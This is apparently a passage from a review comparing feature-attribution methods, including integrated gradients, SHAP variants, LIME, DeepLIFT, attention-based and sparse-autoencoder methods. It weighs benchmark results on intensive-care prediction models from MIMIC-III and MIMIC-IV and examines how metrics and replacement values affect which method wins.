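Two of the methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, treat the network as a black box. Both hide random parts of a record and fit a linear model to the network's predictions for the altered records. Kernel SHAP weights those records so that the result approximates SHAP values. GIM adjusts the gradients in a transformer to account for parts of the network that compensate when others change.

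| Method | Beat a random ranking | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Each count is a number of model-task pairs. Gradient-weighted attention has only six because StageNet has no attention layer.

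Integrated gradients beat the random ranking in all nine pairs, which is unlikely to be luck. If the two were equally good and the pairs independent, this would happen about once in 500 times. The comparison between gradient-weighted attention and integrated gradients is much less clear, since if they were equally good, gradient-weighted attention would still win at least four of six pairs 34% of the time. The pairs also share patients and network designs, which weakens the evidence further. The counts only support calling gradient-weighted attention about as good as integrated gradients, although Fan and colleagues call it the most faithful method.

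Some of the networks predicted poorly. The transformer predicted length of stay with 24% accuracy, compared with 59% for StageNet, and this was the only combination of model and task where gradient-weighted attention did worse than most other methods. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the poor training. However, a faithful method should explain a bad model as well as a good one, so low accuracy alone doesn't explain the result. If the transformer's predictions hardly varied between patients, every method would have produced small changes, and their ranking would mean little.

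### Hours for a database, seconds for a patient

Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality dataset would take 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, which suggests about 41 hours. Gradient-weighted attention was 15 times as fast as integrated gradients, so it would need about 3 hours.

They conclude that black-box methods are computationally infeasible for such models. This is reasonable if every patient in a large database needs an explanation. But 300 hours is only about 8 seconds per patient, and a clinician asking about one patient could wait that long. A researcher could also rank variables from a random sample of 1,000 patients in a little over two hours. A better argument for integrated gradients is that it beat Kernel SHAP in seven of nine pairs and took about a seventh of the time.

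LIME's poor results may be partly due to its use of 200 altered versions of each record. If a record contains more than 200 values, 200 predictions are too few to determine a separate weight for each value. More versions might have helped, but would have taken longer.

### The replacement value can change the winner

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, from November 2026, covers more kinds of network and several ways of removing a value, but again leaves out Grad-CAM. It uses 48 hours of data from each of 28,626 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III and 46,140 in MIMIC-IV to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, and a stay of more than seven days.

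The researchers have a stake in the result because they introduce one of the competing methods. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal values as a small number of active patterns, and a selector that picks the patterns that drive each prediction. Training penalizes the selector if removing its chosen patterns changes the prediction too little. This is close to what comprehensiveness measures, and integrated gradients has no such training. But a version trained with the same objective and without the dictionary of patterns scored only 0.038, so the objective can't account for the whole advantage. The researchers also tried two baselines for the gradient methods and kept the one that gave better scores.

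The following figures are average comprehensiveness on MIMIC-III for a transformer that sorts each measurement into bins. Each removed value was replaced with the same patient's measurement of that variable closest in time.

| Task | Integrated gradients | GradientSHAP | Sparse autoencoder | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.149 | 0.001 |
| Readmission | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.106 | 0.001 |
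| Stay over seven days | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.002 |

Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP both scored well above random on all three tasks, and they beat the researchers' own method on length of stay. Their scores should not count as two separate successes, because both methods used the median of each variable as the baseline. With a single baseline, GradientSHAP uses random points to estimate the same average that integrated gradients calculates from evenly spaced points. Their scores never differed by more than 0.003 on death or length of stay, across all five networks and both databases.

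The next table shows the effect of the replacement value for each network, averaged over tasks and databases. HyMaTE combines a transformer with another kind of sequence model, BAT works on a grid of variables and hours, and STraTS is a transformer that takes raw values instead of bins.

| Network | Integrated gradients, nearest value | Sparse autoencoder, nearest value | Integrated gradients, median | Sparse autoencoder, median |
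|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binned transformer | 0.060 | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| Same, pretrained | 0.051 | 0.076 | 0.086 | 0.071 |
| HyMaTE | 0.049 | 0.097 | 0.098 | 0.099 |
| BAT | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.038 |
| STraTS | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.106 | 0.015 |

When values are replaced with the nearest measurement, the sparse autoencoder scores best on four of the five networks. When they are replaced with the median, integrated gradients scores best on four of the five. This is probably because integrated gradients used the median as its baseline. It measured the effect of moving each value from the median to the patient's own level, and the median test makes the same move in reverse. If a patient's creatinine stays at 3 mg/dL for two days, integrated gradients may rank it first because it is far from the median, but replacing one reading with the next changes nothing. The two tests therefore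 measure different things, and neither result alone establishes which method is more faithful.

Dynamask, which searches for the values whose removal changes the prediction most, is an extreme case. On STraTS, it scored 0.252 when the researchers deleted values and 0.034 when they replaced them with the nearest measurement. The sparse autoencoder did worst on STraTS, and the researchers suggest that the network's internal values do not keep the variables separate enough for their method.

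Integrated gradients had poor sufficiency on four of the five networks that predicted deaths in MIMIC-III, where keeping only the 10% of values it ranked highest was worse than keeping values chosen at random. For length of stay on the binned transformer, however, it did better than random, at 0.016 against 0.034. The difference here comes from the task, although the reason is unclear.

Such a failure would barely affect the combined score that Fan and colleagues used. On the binned transformer predicting death, removing the top 10% gave a comprehensiveness of 0.057, and keeping only that 10% gave a sufficiency of 0.164, so the combined score is 0.057 × (1 − 0.164) = 0.048. The random ranking had much better sufficiency, but its combined score is zero because its comprehensiveness was zero. When both measures are small, the second factor is close to 1, and the score depends almost entirely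 on comprehensiveness. A method can therefore win all nine pairs on this score and still have poor sufficiency.

Faithfulness scores can also differ between patient cohorts. The researchers took the binned transformer they had trained to predict deaths in MIMIC-III and applied it to later MIMIC-IV patients from the same hospital. The model's AUC hardly changed (0.861 on MIMIC-III, 0.864 on MIMIC-IV), but the average comprehensiveness of integrated gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045. The score for the transformer's attention weights stayed almost the same (0.100 and 0.097). A hospital that tests an attribution method on one cohort can't assume that the result will hold for the next, even if the model's predictions remain accurate.

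The study measured plausibility separately, by checking whether the top-ranked values were ones that a standard organ-failure score treats as severe. On the pretrained transformer, WinIT agreed best with that score, with an AUC of 0.611 against 0.549 for integrated gradients, but it was less faithful as measured by comprehensiveness, at 0.030 against 0.051.

### DeepLIFT and attention layers

DeepLIFT did much better in BenchXAI, a framework that Jacqueline Metsch and Anne-Christin Hauschild published in 2025. Metsch's thesis, *Advancing Explainable AI in Medicine* (2025), describes tests on clinical tables, medical images and signals, and biomolecular data, repeated over many random splits into training and test sets. Integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT and a version of DeepLIFT averaged over several baselines performed consistently well, while the performance of other methods varied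 a lot. The thesis abstract names only these four methods, so it provides no evidence for or against Grad-CAM.

The type of network probably explains much of the disagreement about DeepLIFT. In the MIMIC-IV comparison, DeepLIFT did worse than the random ranking on three networks, all with attention layers, while Metsch lists support for attention-based models and transformers as future work. Fan and colleagues suspect that attention layers compensate for changes elsewhere in the network, which a layer-by-layer calculation can miss.

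An older benchmark complicates this explanation. *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) found that gradient-based methods, including DeepLIFT, clearly beat a random ranking on a transformer. But it used remove-and-retrain, which mainly rewards finding values that predict death, so the metric may explain part of the difference.

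Attention weights without gradients give mixed results. When the binned transformer predicted deaths in MIMIC-III, its attention weights had an average comprehensiveness of 0.100, slightly above the 0.086 for integrated gradients. After pretraining, the same network design scored 0.036 for attention and 0.076 for integrated gradients, so a change in training alone reversed the order. Meng and colleagues found that one network's built-in attention scores beat a random ranking but were worse than integrated gradients. The good results for gradient-weighted attention may depend on the gradients, but none of these three studies tested attention both with and without them.

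### Three versions of SHAP

SHAP came close to integrated gradients in one benchmark, fell far behind it in another, and got a perfect score in a third. The three studies used different algorithms, all called SHAP.

The MIMIC-IV comparison used Kernel SHAP, which always scored higher than the random ranking but usually scored lower than integrated gradients. The sparse autoencoder study used TimeSHAP, which first selects a relevant period and then estimates scores for single values within it. On the binned transformer, TimeSHAP reached 15% of the score of integrated gradients when the replacement value was the nearest measurement (0.009 against 0.060), and 58% when it was the median (0.058 against 0.100). The replacement value therefore explains a large part of TimeSHAP's poor performance.

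The perfect score comes from *Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026), which applied SHAP, LIME and Anchors (a method that produces if-then rules) to a random forest. The study used four public healthcare tables with 520 to 26,284 rows, covering Caesarean sections, diabetic eye disease, breast cancer and early diabetes. It did not test Grad-CAM or any other gradient method. A random forest's output is constant between its trees' thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

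For forests, TreeSHAP calculates attributions that add up exactly to the prediction. Qureshi and colleagues measured fidelity as how closely the output reconstructed from an explanation matched the model's output. TreeSHAP scored 1.000 on every table, and LIME scored between 0.791 and 0.890. The researchers point out that TreeSHAP's score is built into the algorithm, so it doesn't show that TreeSHAP did better in a fair comparison.

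This kind of fidelity is also weaker than faithfulness because, like completeness, it depends only on the total of the feature scores. An explanation that swapped the scores of glucose and age would still have a fidelity of 1.000.

A low score on this measure is more informative. For diabetic eye disease, LIME's linear approximation gave the same yes-or-no prediction as the forest for only 54% of patients, hardly better than a coin toss. The rank correlation between LIME's and SHAP's top variables was 0.08 on that dataset and 0.66 on the early diabetes dataset. A hospital could therefore have published two almost unrelated rankings of the variables used by the same forest.

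The study also illustrates that a gradient method may be of little use on a small table. Its only neural network, TabNet, ran with default settings and was right for 43% of breast cancer cases and 40% of early diabetes cases, while the forest was right for 97% and 99%. Better settings might have made TabNet more accurate, but with a gap this wide, the first choice would be the forest, which gradient methods can't explain.

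### The one convolutional network

The benchmark by Meng and colleagues is the oldest of these and the only one that reports separate results for a mainly convolutional network. They used the first 24 hours of 43,005 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV, with 164 variables, to predict death in hospital. They compared eleven attribution methods, not including Grad-CAM, on five networks.

Gradient-based methods ranked the values much better than chance on two recurrent networks and the transformer, but not on the temporal convolutional network, which slides its filters along the time axis. Meng and colleagues measured the area under the performance curve from remove-and-retrain, where lower is better. With a performance measure suited to rare outcomes, the area was 0.581 for the best gradient method and 0.605 for a random ranking. With AUC, it was 0.896 and 0.901.

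The test's design may have hidden real differences. The researchers filled gaps by copying results forwards and backwards in time, so a retrained network could often recover a removed value from the next hour. For integrated gradients, they also used a baseline of random numbers between 0 and 1, which doesn't represent any particular kind of patient. But plain gradients, which need no baseline, also failed on the convolutional network.

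The test could still identify a better ranking. ArchDetect, which inserts one value at a time into a record of zeros and measures the squared change in output per unit, came first on all five networks. Part of its lead may come from the metric. For a linear model, ArchDetect's score is the squared weight, which is the same for every patient. Remove-and-retrain would then delete the same cells from every record, so the new network could not learn from them. If a method multiplies by the patient's value, its rankings differ between patients, so remove-and-retrain deletes different cells from different records and leaves more for the new network to use.

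Meng and colleagues also compared ArchDetect's rankings across networks. For any two networks, at least two-thirds of the variables in either top 50 appeared in both. They considered this agreement necessary for the method to be correct because the true set of important features is unique, but equally accurate networks can rely on different variables. They also found that the 65 of 164 variables ArchDetect ranked highly for at least one network included 26 of the 37 variables from established severity scores. Chance would have produced about 15 matches, so the overlap is evidence that the rankings are plausible, but it doesn't establish that they are faithful to the networks.

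Later benchmarks addressed some of these limits. Fan and colleagues describe a 2024 comparison by Brankovic and colleagues that covered several tasks and whose title calls the most popular methods "untrustworthy but could be useful". Their description does not mention Grad-CAM. Fan and colleagues' own study added a systematic comparison of models and tasks, public code and gradient-weighted attention. It tested the trained networks directly instead of retraining them, so its scores better reflect what a given model uses. The sparse autoencoder study then showed how much those scores depend on the replacement value.

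None of the later studies repeated the test on a temporal convolutional network, so it is unclear whether gradient methods fail on such networks in general or only in that benchmark. The failure also does not show how Grad-CAM would have performed, because Grad-CAM uses only the gradients of the later layers. Grad-CAM would also have been hard to include in the benchmark, because temporal convolutional networks usually combine all variables at each time step, as ISeeU did. A fair comparison would need a network that keeps the variables separate, as the model of disseminated intravascular coagulation does.
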